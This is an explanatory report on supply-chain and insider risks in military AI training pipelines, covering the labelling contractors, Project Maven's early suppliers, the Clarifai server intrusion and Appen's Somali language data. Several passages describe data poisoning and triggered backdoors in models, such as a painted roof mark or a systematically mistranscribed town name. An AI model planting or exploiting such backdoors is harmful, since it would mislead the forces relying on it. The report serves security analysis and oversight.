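# Supply-chain security for military AI: contractors, data handlers and insiders in the training pipeline

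## How a military AI model is built and who handles its data

A military AI model is software that learns from examples to do tasks such as finding vehicles in drone video or summarising intelligence reports. Engineers run a learning algorithm that adjusts the model until its answers match the ones attached to many examples. Whoever supplies or labels the examples therefore influences what the model does later. In the United States, many of these people work for companies, as they have since 2017, when Project Maven brought technology firms into the analysis of drone footage.

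The training pipeline consists of collecting raw data, cleaning and labelling it, and training a model on it. Securing its supply chain means knowing who handles the data at each step, what they could do with it and which rules bind them. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has long asked such questions about aircraft parts. Data is harder to guard because someone can copy or alter it from a home computer in another country and leave nothing visibly missing.

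The US Army has made public an outline of its AI pipeline. Patel and Anderson (2024), in *Project Linchpin*, described the Army's first long-term budgeted programme devoted to AI and presented its work as a loop: data holdings, labelling, training, verification, deployment, and feedback from the field into the next round. The programme is changing, and Brigadier General Kevin Chaney, whose office runs it, said in October 2025 that the Army would probably rename it, though he did not expect the Army to abandon the capability (Minadeo, 2025, *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances*).

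### From sensor footage to a working model

Suppose the Army wants a model that finds air-defence vehicles from above. A drone crew or satellite company first records the footage, and archive staff store it. These people can copy all of the material in its most complete form, with time, place and sensor settings attached. If one of them removes or replaces a file before anybody has made a reference copy, reviewers will have nothing to compare the data with later.

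Programme staff and the AI company's engineers then choose the training images and fix the list of classes, the types of object the model must tell apart. To give an idea of the scale, *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) presents a public dataset of satellite images covering more than 1,400 square kilometres, with over 1 million marked objects in 60 classes. DIUx, a Pentagon office that works with technology firms, released the dataset. Its classes are generic and public, but in a real targeting project the class list may be the most revealing document, because it shows what the military wants to find and is short enough to memorise.

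Selection also determines how many examples each class gets. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) reports hundreds of thousands of examples in xView's most common classes and fewer than 1,000 in its rarest. Fifty wrong labels would make up more than 5 per cent of a class with fewer than 1,000 examples, but only 0.05 per cent of a class with 100,000. Rare military vehicles are likely to fall in the small classes, where one person's errors have the most effect.

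Cleaning removes corrupt files, duplicates and mismatched formats. Alan Shark of George Mason University told European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's New Project Linchpin* (2025) that Army sensor data had historically been "siloed, unlabeled, or 'dirty'", and that the Army lacks enough skilled staff and must rely heavily on outside contractors. Some of those contractors supply tools instead of people. *Army selects six winners in xTech AI Grand Challenge competition* (Hepburn, 2025) describes winning products that verify data automatically or enlarge a dataset by adding modified copies of existing data. A cleaning tool has to open every file and may rewrite any of them, so its maker should count as a data handler even if none of its employees ever looks at an image.

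Data labelling, or annotation, means marking raw data with the answers the model should learn. For the vehicle finder, a worker draws a box around each vehicle and picks a class from the list. The worker sees the image, the class names and the written instructions, and can photograph the screen even where the software blocks downloads. Because the worker also writes the answers, the most junior person in the pipeline directly influences the model. Toh and Ayoub (2026) found in *The Business of Military AI* that the Army had spent more than $100 million since 2021 on labelling by Scale AI, a San Francisco company. Patel and Anderson counted over a million labels from a partnership with the Pentagon's central AI office, and they call for "trusted labeling resources" in their outline without defining the term.

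Reviewers then check the labels and can overwrite them. Lam and colleagues put the xView dataset through three stages of quality control, but mistakes remained. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) relays criticism that some ships in the dataset lack the ship label and that vehicles in car parks are not always labeled with the correct class. Nobody has suggested that these errors were deliberate, but they indicate that this kind of review misses some wrong labels, and a reviewer could not easily tell a planted error from an accidental one.

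Machine-learning engineers train the model, often on a cloud company's computers. They can read the whole dataset, copy it and the finished model, and change either. Linchpin's plan places this work in secure environments at several levels of classification. At the higher levels, the engineers would need a security clearance, which is government permission, granted after an investigation, to have access to classified information. But Sek Chai, co-founder of the AI company Latent AI, told European Security & Defence that "the majority of the model can be developed beforehand", with the restricted infrastructure kept for the models and data that require it. Suppliers like Chai's firm gain from this arrangement. If he is right, people without clearances can do most of the building.

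Testers run the model on images that it has not seen. The makers of xView held back part of their data for this purpose. Anyone who can read the held-back part can pass it to the developers, whose model could then score well because it was trained on the test images. Scores can also mislead without a leak if the same labellers marked both the training and test images, because their mistakes then count as correct answers. Patel and Anderson also assign the search for trojans to this step. A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a painted mark on a vehicle's roof. A test set in which no vehicle carries the mark would not expose it.

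Work on a model continues after deployment. Bradley Boyd, a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, told European Security & Defence that an enemy will most likely change how its equipment looks, which will quickly make the model's data out of date. Linchpin's lead, Bharat Patel, told DefenseScoop in 2023 that when a new type of data causes "model drift", a decline in performance, engineers bring that data back into the pipeline, retrain the model and return it to the field. The Army also wants developers and soldiers to adjust models near the front, according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. Each round of retraining brings in new data and new people, so a workforce check done at the start of a contract soon becomes outdated.

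### Contractor tiers and the labelling market

A prime contractor holds the contract with the government. Subcontractors work for the prime or for one another in lower tiers. Nissen, Gronager and colleagues observed in *Deliver Uncompromised*, a supply-chain strategy from the research organisation MITRE, that the Pentagon has the most influence over the companies it contracts with directly, which leaves it with less over subcontractors.

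The Pentagon also knows less about suppliers further down the chain. *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examined what the Pentagon knows about its more than 200,000 suppliers. The main federal procurement database lists the United States as the country of origin for 114 of 115 active F-35 fighter contracts, but it leaves out subcontracts. Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, found Chinese magnets in some of the aircraft and told the government. For the MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that collects surveillance footage, officials identified the prime contractor and three tiers of suppliers, mostly American and some European. A separate, deeper analysis found Chinese involvement further down.

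The cause is partly contractual. GAO found that the Pentagon had not required prime contractors to report where lower-tier suppliers make their goods, and that voluntary requests get poor results. When the Defense Logistics Agency approached 63 suppliers, 22 declined or did not respond, and only five had given complete answers by the time of the audit. Some suppliers cited the lack of a requirement, and others cited the extra work or their trade secrets. GAO examined goods, not data services, so its figures apply to data labelling only by analogy. Labelling is probably harder to trace, because an inspector can take a magnet out of an aircraft and ask who made it, but nobody can tell who drew a box around a truck in an image unless somebody kept a log.

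Business-database records list almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling, according to *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's March 2026 study for the Dutch research centre SOMO. Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediary firms for data work, 18 of them linked to Amazon. She relied on public sources and expects the count to be incomplete. These figures cover civilian AI. Scale AI is among the intermediaries and also labels data for the Army, but this does not prove that the same workers serve both civilian and military customers.

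Some intermediaries run offices and employ their labellers. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports a worker's account of biometric check-in and constant activity tracking at the Nairobi site of Sama, one such firm. Others are crowdwork platforms, which pay independent contractors by the task. AFP (2025) interviewed a Venezuelan woman in Medellín who labels for five platforms from her home, for between 5 and 25 US cents a task. A firm with an office can verify who is doing the work, which is harder for a platform that deals with remote workers through accounts.

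Clients and data workers in these chains often do not know who the other party is. Arends describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. Tech Policy Press' *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* reports that workers often do not know which global firm they serve. Using American suppliers does not by itself solve this problem. AWU-CWA, a technology workers' union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and found that they too were employed through "complex webs of contractors". Most of this research comes from labour advocates concerned with pay and conditions. It describes the structure of the market well but offers little direct evidence on security.

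### A hypothetical chain

The hypothetical supply chain below follows the vehicle finder through six parties and shows how protection can weaken without anyone breaking a rule. It involves one further category of information, controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the US government does not classify but which rules require it to protect. It also involves the flow-down clause, a contract term that requires a contractor to impose the same duty on its subcontractors.

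| Party | What its people can see | What vetting or duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Classified drone archive, full target list | Clearances for all staff on the project |
| Prime contractor | Classified footage, target list | Clearances; security clauses in the contract |
| AI company | Unclassified aerial images marked as CUI, class list | Flow-down clause from the prime; clearances for a few engineers |
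| Labelling platform | Commercial satellite images, class list, instructions | Ordinary commercial terms and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Regional vendor | The same images, in batches | Whatever the platform asks of its vendors |
| Individual worker | One image at a time, class names, instructions | An accuracy test and a payment account |

The security requirements stop being passed down between the AI company and the platform. The company needs more training images than the agency has released, so it buys commercial satellite images. Nobody has classified these or marked them as CUI, and the company's lawyers conclude that the flow-down clause does not cover them. The lawyers may be right about the images, but the class list is sent with them, and a reader in another country can infer a good deal about the job's purpose from "mobile radar, launcher, reload vehicle."

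A stricter lawyer could have written the clause into the platform's contract. The platform would then have had to secure its networks and promptly report any breach to the company. It might still have known little about the people doing the work, because a duty to protect information doesn't require it to investigate people. According to Silva, Amazon screens the labelling vendors on its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity, technology controls and whether employees sign non-disclosure agreements, none of which is a background check. The Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors, CMMC, also concerns cybersecurity.

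Further down the contracting chain, the regional vendor hires workers by the week and lets two of them share a login to meet a deadline. The platform's records show the two as one experienced labeller with good scores, and the agency's records show only the prime contractor.

### Disclosure, tampering and dependence

Such a chain can lead to three kinds of harm. Nissen and colleagues quote a Pentagon counterintelligence director who wanted forces to receive equipment whose critical information and technology had not been "lost, stolen, denied, degraded" or sold. Those verbs fall fairly naturally into the three kinds.

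Disclosure means that someone learns what the military looks for, or how well it can see. Leaked images can reveal this, but so can the class list or the labelling instructions alone. Commercial firms take the risk seriously, even when it comes from a change of ownership rather than a hack. Silva recounts that when Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, Google quickly moved to cut its ties with the company, reportedly to keep its own priorities and data away from a rival.

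Tampering means altering the data. Deliberate tampering is called data poisoning, in which someone adds or changes training data so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. A crude poisoner might label launchers as lorries to make the model worse at finding them. A subtler one would plant a backdoor, which leaves the model accurate except when its trigger appears. Researchers have done this in experiments. GAO uses "back doors" in an older sense, for hidden routes in supplied technology through which a foreign power can gather intelligence, which is a form of disclosure rather than tampering.

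A supplier that an army depends on can withdraw or be put under pressure. GAO lists the cut-off of supplies among the main dangers of foreign sourcing. Ordinary business decisions, including domestic ones, can also disrupt data work. Arends reports that in April 2026 Sama announced redundancies for more than 1,000 people in Nairobi after Meta gave notice on a contract. Scale AI said a month after its own deal with Meta that it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Silva does not report any effect on Scale AI's military work, but an army that buys labelling from a mostly civilian industry relies on a workforce whose jobs also depend on customers the army does not control.

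### Malicious, careless and impersonating insiders

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access causes harm, on purpose or by mistake. A malicious insider intends the harm, whether for money, out of conviction or because a relative has been threatened. A careless insider might mislabel a radar at the end of a long shift, or paste the instructions into a public chat to ask a colleague for help. An impersonating insider has obtained access under someone else's name, so the person using the account has not passed the checks.

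The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A background investigation can identify motives and pressures that might lead someone to cause harm, but it doesn't prevent mistakes caused by fatigue. Training and second reviews reduce honest mistakes, but a patient saboteur can learn what reviewers let pass. A clearance is only as useful against an impersonator as the proof that the cleared person is the one doing the work.

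Motive is also hard to infer from the data, because a false label entered through a valid account looks the same whichever kind of insider entered it. Investigators need data provenance, a record of where data came from, who changed it and when, but even a perfect record identifies only the account, not the person using it. Linchpin's plans include this kind of tracking, called "data lineage".

### When the model comes before the contract

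With the vehicle finder, the Army states a need and the data work follows. A company adapting a commercial language model for military use has done much of the data work before the defence customer arrives. It has already trained a base model on text from across the web and refined it with human feedback, in which people rate or rewrite the model's answers. That feedback work can draw on the same outsourced labour as image labelling. Toh and Ayoub note that the Pentagon engaged OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google in July 2025 to prototype military uses of their models, and that it gained access to Anthropic's through the systems of Palantir and Amazon. Flow-down clauses in a defence contract cannot bind people who finished their part before the contract existed.

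No one could list all the people who handle a military model's training data. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) distinguishes the creators who write or label data from the hosts who store it, the aggregators who define a collection and the users who train on it. One organisation may fill every role for a small image set. A web-scale collection may consist only of links, and the creators and hosts may not know they are in it. The page behind a link can change after the aggregator lists it, so an attacker who registers an expired web address from the list can decide what the next user downloads. Where curation is weak, an attacker can also pose as an ordinary contributor. Sheh and Geappen add that most vendors of base models allow little or no tracing of their own suppliers.

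Building on a general-purpose base model changes the risks. Disclosure is a minor concern while the base model is being trained, because people whose web pages are used learn nothing about military interests. It becomes a concern again once the armed forces refine the model on their own documents. Tampering is harder to investigate because the possible culprits are not limited to a known group. Dependence on suppliers probably grows most. An army unhappy with its labelling company can hire another and retrain a vehicle-detection model, but only a handful of firms can supply a leading base model. Toh and Ayoub, who are critical of the Pentagon's haste in this field, question whether the department can obtain the data it would need to examine such proprietary systems independently.

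## Project Maven's first contractors: anonymous labellers and a compromised server

Project Maven began in April 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, so that analysts could decide more quickly what deserved their attention. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, created a team for it, officially named the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) put the military's fleet at 1,100 drones.

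A private company handled drone footage for Maven before the project formally existed. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven, describes the demonstration that won Work's approval. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021, paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Work then wanted AI in the field by the end of the year. The team met his deadline in Somalia, but special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it.

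That schedule left a few months to hire suppliers, label data and train models. During those months, Google used anonymous crowd workers, and a server at the startup Clarifai was compromised.

### Prime contractor and subcontractors

ECS Federal, a technology company in Fairfax, Virginia, held Maven's prime contract. Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD* describes the company as Maven's primary support contractor since September 2017. The original award is probably the one in Army Contracting Command's *Award Notice for Machine Learning and Computer Vision Engineering Services effort* (2017), which records a $36.9 million contract with ECS dated 29 September. The notice does not mention Maven, so the match depends on the company, the date and the type of work. It lists no subcontractors and gives the ECS office in Fairfax as the only place of performance,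 so an outsider could not have used it to trace Maven's data any further.

Google worked under ECS. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, telling colleagues in September 2017 that the contract was "not direct with Google but through a partner (ECS)". The contract also barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Black valued the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Her total is lower than the award notice's, perhaps because she was estimating or the award also paid for other work. She added that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's cloud security certification, so Google evidently won the work before the certification was finished.

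The arrangement became public in March 2018, when Gizmodo and The Intercept reported it. Even Google's employees were poorly informed. Diane Greene, who ran the company's cloud business, told them that the contract was worth only $9 million.

Federal spending records contain little about Google's role. *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)* (Poulson, 2021) examined the subcontracts listed under three later ECS contracts for Maven and did not find Google, although the Pentagon had confirmed that the company was a subcontractor to ECS. This may be partly because the earliest of these contracts began in September 2018, a year after Google's work. Poulson also raises the possibility that Google worked through Carahsoft, a reseller of Google products that is listed in the records for training-data analysis and an object-detection algorithm. If so, there was another company between Google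 and the Pentagon.

Clarifai, a New York startup that sells image-recognition software, had a separate agreement. SC Media reports a six-month, $7 million contract to analyse drone footage. BloombergQuint's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy* attributes the figure to Amy Liu, the former employee who later sued the company. Clarifai's direct customer in 2017 is less clear. Its documented subcontracts with ECS date from the later contracts that Poulson studied, so it may have worked under ECS from the start or dealt with the government directly. Which of these it did would have affected whom it had to inform first when something went wrong.

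### The crowd workers

In October 2017 Google sent raw images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, according to emails obtained by The Intercept. CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight and now part of the data company Appen, ran a crowdwork platform. Such platforms can pay as little as $1 an hour. CrowdFlower's workers labelled buildings, trees and other objects for Google's model. The project produced results over the following month, while engineers improved the guidelines.

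In a September 2018 interview, Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed the company's role and said the workers had not known they were working for Google or the military. He said most customers chose to remain anonymous. A former worker told The Intercept that tasks usually came with a reason, such as helping machines to recognise a product, but did not name the company that would receive the data. Google's own staff knew far more, and on 27 October, the month in which the images went to CrowdFlower, a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the Air Force analysts who would use the software.

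Google sent military training data to Figure Eight, a crowdwork platform with many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as the United States, before the public knew that Google was working for the military. The platform's Russian membership does not establish that anyone in Russia labelled a Maven image. Crowdwork platforms often let customers restrict a task to certain countries, and The Intercept does not report whether Google did so.

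The images were wide-area motion imagery, in which a camera repeatedly records a large area, sometimes a whole town, so that an analyst can follow a vehicle forwards or backwards in time. The Intercept calls them satellite images, but Poulson describes wide-area imagery as a form of drone surveillance, and the cameras usually fly on aircraft. The distinction matters for security because a drone image can show where somebody chose to send the drone, whereas satellites follow predictable orbits.

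A worker with bad intentions might have been able to find the place shown in such a picture by matching its road junctions and building outlines to a public map. The smallest recognisable object suggests the camera's resolution, and the width of the scene shows how much ground it covers. An enemy who knew both could better judge what he could do in the open without an analyst noticing. How serious this would have been depends on where the camera was, which The Intercept does not report. Footage from a test flight over the United States would have revealed much less than footage from a current operation.

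The labelling instructions were probably less sensitive than the images, at least if they covered only ordinary categories such as buildings and trees. But successive versions could show which objects the labellers or the model confused, which would help someone hide from the model. Google's documents also describe the intended product, which would let officials click on a building and see the people and vehicles associated with it. A labeller who knew this could have understood why someone would pay to have a picture of an ordinary street labelled.

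Keeping the customer anonymous gave the data some protection. A spy can't easily find the Pentagon's images on a platform where nobody knows whose they are, and a worker who thinks he is helping a mapping company has no reason to sabotage the job. But the protection was temporary. After the press revealed Google's role in March 2018, a worker who had saved screenshots five months earlier could have guessed whose images they were. Google could have foreseen this, since Black had warned her colleagues in September 2017 that the company's involvement "will eventually get out".

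Honest workers who didn't know the images were sensitive also had no reason to report a colleague who was copying them, or a stranger who offered money for an account. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, told The Intercept that crowd workers should have the right to know what they are working on, particularly when it is morally or politically controversial. Her argument was about democracy at work. For security, telling workers makes sense only if the employer also knows who they are, because on an open platform any hostile user would find out too.

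The Intercept reports no leak or tampering, but neither Google nor Figure Eight has publicly described checking the labels for sabotage. Such a check would also have been difficult at the time. According to Kraus, more than half of the detections Maven's models made in early use were wrong. Poor labels, poor video or immature software may have contributed, so bad results alone would not have indicated sabotage.

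### The server at Clarifai

In June 2018 WIRED reported that someone in Russia had broken into a Clarifai server while the company was working on Maven. Much of the story came from a lawsuit by Amy Liu. ClearanceJobs' *Project Maven Data Breach Alleged in Civil Suit* (2018) says that Liu, an Air Force captain and former Clarifai marketing executive who had worked on the project, claimed wrongful termination. BloombergQuint reported that she had also filed a complaint with the Pentagon that month.

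Infosecurity Magazine's *Clarifai Tries to Clear Up News of Compromised Server* quotes from a redacted copy of the suit that Liu supplied. The suit alleges that Clarifai discovered the intrusion on or about 7 November 2017, and that the intruder was in Russia or using a Russian internet address. The intruder may have reached the company's servers "without much trouble". During the investigation somebody deleted a file from the server, which wiped some of the evidence. The company said this was an accident, a word the suit puts in quotation marks. Liu also alleged that Clarifai gave her a choice between immediate dismissal and resignation with six weeks' pay if she signed an agreement not to disclose the hack.

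Besides the suit, WIRED's reporters saw an incident report that said the attack could have compromised all of Clarifai's code and much of its customer data, according to Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached*. Two people also told them that the company did not inform the Pentagon for at least several weeks.

Clarifai's founder and chief executive, Matthew Zeiler, replied the next day in *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018). He wrote that the company had found an "untargeted bot", a program that attacks whatever machine it reaches, on an isolated research server, and that an independent security firm had helped determine that the bot did not access any data, algorithms or code. He added that customers' systems ran on separate infrastructure and that government customers did not use Clarifai's infrastructure at all. According to Zeiler, the company had voluntarily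 informed its customers after a full assessment and had notified the relevant team at the Pentagon. Clarifai also told Infosecurity Magazine that it had dismissed Liu for lawful business reasons.

The two sides' accounts differ less than the headlines suggested, since both agree that something hostile was on a Clarifai server in the autumn of 2017. The suit leaves open the possibility that the intruder only used a Russian address, and a program that attacks machines at random could well use one. The evidence therefore does not establish that the company was "hacked by Russia", and no public finding ties the intrusion to the Russian government.

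They also may not conflict much on timing. Zeiler does not say when Clarifai notified the Pentagon, but he says it notified customers after an assessment that included an outside audit, which can easily take several weeks. The company may have thought it responsible to establish the facts before alarming anyone. But defence contractors generally have 72 hours to report an incident that affects protected military information. Whether this deadline applied depended on what the server held and on the terms of Clarifai's contract, neither of which is public.

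The main disagreement is over what the intruder reached. The incident report described what the attack could have compromised, and Zeiler described what the later investigation found. Both may be accurate, because investigations often narrow an early list of worst cases. But if the deleted file was the intruder's program or a record of its activity, the outside firm had less evidence, and its finding that the bot accessed nothing would be less certain. Clarifai did not publish the firm's report with its reply.

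Zeiler's defence is most convincing for the drone footage. If government customers kept their work off Clarifai's machines, an intruder there could not have copied the Pentagon's video. The defence is less complete for the software, because keeping a customer's data on a separate server does not protect the customer from a compromised product. In the same post, Zeiler wrote that Maven used the same widely available version of Clarifai's technology as any other customer. Someone who secretly changed that technology at the company could therefore have affected the military's version without touching a military network. Zeiler says the bot did not access any code, and nobody has produced evidence of a change.

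ClearanceJobs, Axios, SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine covered the suit when it became public, so their reports contain allegations and denials but no ruling or settlement. Liu's account of her dismissal and the deleted file is one party's version of events.

The industry relies on non-disclosure agreements, and Zeiler mentioned as a sign of good practice that every Clarifai employee had signed one. Such agreements discourage people from talking about images and class lists, but an employer can also use one to keep a breach quiet, as Liu alleges Clarifai tried to do with her separation agreement. The public learned of this incident from a former employee and her lawsuit, seven months after it happened.

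The Pentagon continued to work with Clarifai. Later in 2018 the company set up a Washington subsidiary, Neural Net One, exclusively for government work, according to a Bloomberg article that R/GA Ventures republished. Poulson found more than $25 million in later subcontracts from ECS to Clarifai, some of it for facial recognition and for bringing video analysis onto classified networks.

### Changes of supplier after 2018

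Google left because of employee protests, not data security. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and about a dozen resigned, and on 1 June 2018 the company said it would let the contract expire in March 2019. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Google's Kent Walker told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over and use ordinary Google cloud computing for some of the work. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new company.

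Google's algorithms stayed in use after its engineers left. Kraus recounts that the new company maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought it and stopped the Maven work. The Pentagon lost two suppliers for the same software in about a year, one to a staff protest and the other to a takeover. After each change, new people had to maintain a model they had not built. To trace a suspicious result back to its labels, the new engineers would have needed records from Google and Figure Eight, neither of which was still involved in the project.

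ECS remained the prime contractor, and the number of companies under it grew. The table shows contract periods and payments that Poulson took from federal records. The payment figures come from Poulson (2024), *$142 million AI drone warfare contract from 'Project Maven' was silently erased*. The table also lists some of the subcontractors from his 2021 study and from Poulson (2022), *Data Fusion, “Publicly Available Information”, and Project Maven*.

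| ECS contract | Period | Total paid | Subcontractors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubera | September 2018 to August 2022 | $189.9 million | Microsoft, Clarifai, Palantir, Scale AI, CrowdAI |
| Pavement | February 2020 to February 2023 | $142.4 million | Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Clarifai, Maxar |
| Avalanche | April 2020 to March 2023 | $117.1 million | Amazon Web Services, Rebellion Defense, IBM |

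Together these contracts paid out about $449 million, roughly twelve times the 2017 award. Microsoft received $31.6 million, the most of any subcontractor, partly for analysing wide-area imagery, the kind of data that Google had sent to CrowdFlower.

Subcontract descriptions give some idea of how data handling changed. One company received $8 million to deploy and manage Maven's applications in classified cloud systems. Clarifai developed models for satellite images on both classified networks and the Army's Secure Unclassified Network. In January 2021 ECS hired Rebellion Defense, a defence software startup, to improve the quality of labels on radar images from the MQ-9 drone. Two months later ECS hired it again to improve the processing of captured enemy material, with additional logging and auditing. It is unclear from the descriptions who drew the labels or what checks they had passed.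 Work on an unclassified network may be open to people without clearances.

### The inspector general's review

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examines how officials supervised four contracts and one cooperative agreement awarded between September 2018 and February 2020. Three of the contracts, including Kubera and Pavement, went to ECS, and the fourth went to MORSE Corporation. The cooperative agreement went to Carnegie Mellon University. The 2017 award predates this period, so the evaluation does not assess the CrowdFlower work or the Clarifai incident.

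Its main conclusion was that officials had monitored the contracts successfully and in line with federal rules. They met the contractors and checked the finances every week, and inspected the algorithms' performance at each round of testing and fielding. The supervision depended on very few people. One official at the Army Research Laboratory oversaw all five awards from day to day, and the head of the Maven team served as technical monitor for the contracts.

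The inspectors criticised the team for never writing its methods down. They warned that mistakes would become more likely as the programme grew and staff moved on. The team responded with a description of roles, a standard operating procedure and an acquisition guide, and the inspectors closed their recommendation on documentation. A second recommendation, that the Pentagon's acquisition office study Maven's methods for wider use, was still open when the report came out in January 2022.

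The review provides limited evidence about the security of training data. The inspectors interviewed officials at three government organisations and read contract documents, progress reports and invoices. They listed no contractor or subcontractor among their interviews, and the pandemic kept them from visiting the government offices. They examined whether officials made sure that the government received what it had paid for. A supplier could have delivered an accurate model on time and still have sent the images to people whose names it did not know, and officials would not necessarily have learned of this in the weekly meetings.

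The inspectors' appendix mentions two earlier reports that are closer to the subject. A June 2020 audit of AI projects found that four Pentagon components and two contractors had not consistently applied the security controls meant to protect their data from internal and external threats. The appendix does not name the contractors, so the finding cannot be linked to Maven's suppliers, but it shows that such lapses occurred in military AI work. The other report, from November 2019, is a classified evaluation of Maven itself. If the inspectors examined either of the 2017 episodes, they may have done so there.

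### Maven's supply chain in 2026

Outsiders can now find less information about these contracts than they could in 2021. The inspector general's report marked the code names of the ECS contracts as controlled unclassified information, although Poulson had published two of the names four months earlier from the government's spending website. In 2024 he found that all records of the Pavement contract and a related $52 million contract had disappeared from the two main federal databases. Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that a defence official justified the deletions by citing exemptions in the procurement rules, including one for national security.

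Such deletions are reasonable on security grounds, because a public list of small companies describing what each one does for Maven would help a foreign intelligence service choose targets. But these records had been online for years and Poulson's organisation keeps copies, so a competent service could still find them. The deletions mostly affect journalists, researchers and members of the public who want to know which companies handle the data. According to Kraus, Maven's budget is classified, and the programme has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years.

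The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over Maven's work on such imagery in 2023, ExecutiveBiz reports. ECS has kept its position throughout and still presents itself as the programme's prime integrator in an April 2026 brochure, *The NGA Maven Program*. Palantir, once one of many subcontractors, now makes the Maven Smart System, the software through which much of the military sees Maven's results.

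Mistakes in the training data could do more damage today than in 2017, when the users in Somalia could unplug the software. By 2022 an Army corps was using Maven to find possible Russian targets for Ukraine, and once passed on 267 in a day. Kraus writes that all the US armed services now use Maven, that NATO bought its own version in 2025, and that the software reportedly supported operations against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president in the first half of 2026. A person still decides whether to strike, but one officer described approving the software's suggestions in rapid succession, which leaves little time to notice that a model has learned something wrong.

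## Commercial data suppliers: Appen's uninformed workers and Surge AI's Chinese customers

The US armed forces also buy training data from companies that work mostly for commercial customers. Disputes over two such suppliers became public in 2026. One concerned Appen, an Australian company whose gig workers did not know that the military was among its customers. Appen now owns the platform Google used for its Maven images. The other concerned Surge AI, which has worked for the US Army and Air Force. Surge and three other American vendors reportedly sell training data to Chinese laboratories.

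### Appen's language data

Appen, founded in Sydney in 1996, sells collections of text and recorded speech that software companies use to teach computers a language. It says it has a million workers, who together speak more than 500 languages. Many are poorly paid gig workers. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom, found that US military agencies awarded Appen contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. The Air Force and the Army's contracting arm funded most of the projects. The Bureau's findings appear in the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026).

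Some of this work related to surveillance flights. Between 2015 and 2017 Appen held three subcontracts, worth a total of $287,500, to supply language data files for a project called "tactical language interpreter". One of them mentions the Rivet Joint, an Air Force aircraft that can intercept communications from 150 miles away. The Bureau values Appen's Rivet Joint work at $145,000, which may already be included in the $287,500. The work was for Big Safari, a secretive Air Force unit that fits surveillance aircraft with new equipment.

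The Bureau could not establish what the data was for. The Air Force may have used it to train software to process intercepted speech, to test a new capability or to train crews. Some evidence supports the first possibility. Budget documents from 2015 show that the Air Force wanted the fleet to analyse audio better, and a veterans' newsletter describes an AI system of the same name that would "streamline voice data processing". It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that Appen's files helped to train a military model. The Bureau sent freedom-of-information requests to several military units, but most did not respond or said they had found no relevant records. One sent 720 pages, all blacked out. Appen did not respond to the Bureau, and the British Ministry of Defence, which has three Rivet Joints of its own, declined to comment.

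Two other military contracts mention Somali. Appen sold a database of transcribed Somali telephone conversations under one of them, for building speech recognition systems. The other was for an Air Force research project on "speech and audio exploitation technologies for support of military applications". Both were at the stage of research where engineers build and test prototypes. The Bureau saw no evidence linking either to the Rivet Joint.

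Sanctions made it hard to recruit and pay people in Somalia, so Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya, where almost 3 million live, more than 300,000 of them in refugee camps. One of them, whom the Bureau calls Ismail, had left Somalia as a child and worked for Appen at various times between 2015 and 2018 while living in Kakuma, a remote camp in the north-west. He listened to short recordings, some from news reports or public meetings, and typed exactly what he heard, including interruptions. One clip might be about a market and the next about security in a city. He and his friends asked each other what the transcripts were for. The platform did not show them the project manager's name.

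US forces have been fighting in Somalia since at least 2007, so Ismail may have been helping a military that was active in the country he had fled. The Bureau could not connect his tasks to a defence contract. Appen also sold language data to technology companies, and could have sold the same transcripts to both kinds of customer. The Pulitzer Center republished the story under a headline that states as fact that the workers helped the military, but the article says only that they may have done so.

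Tampering with this kind of data is probably more dangerous than disclosing it. A clip from a news broadcast contains no secret, although a large order for Somali telephone speech suggests that somebody wants to listen to Somali calls. But if a transcriber always replaced the name of a certain town with a similar-sounding word, the finished software might miss the town whenever a speaker mentioned it.

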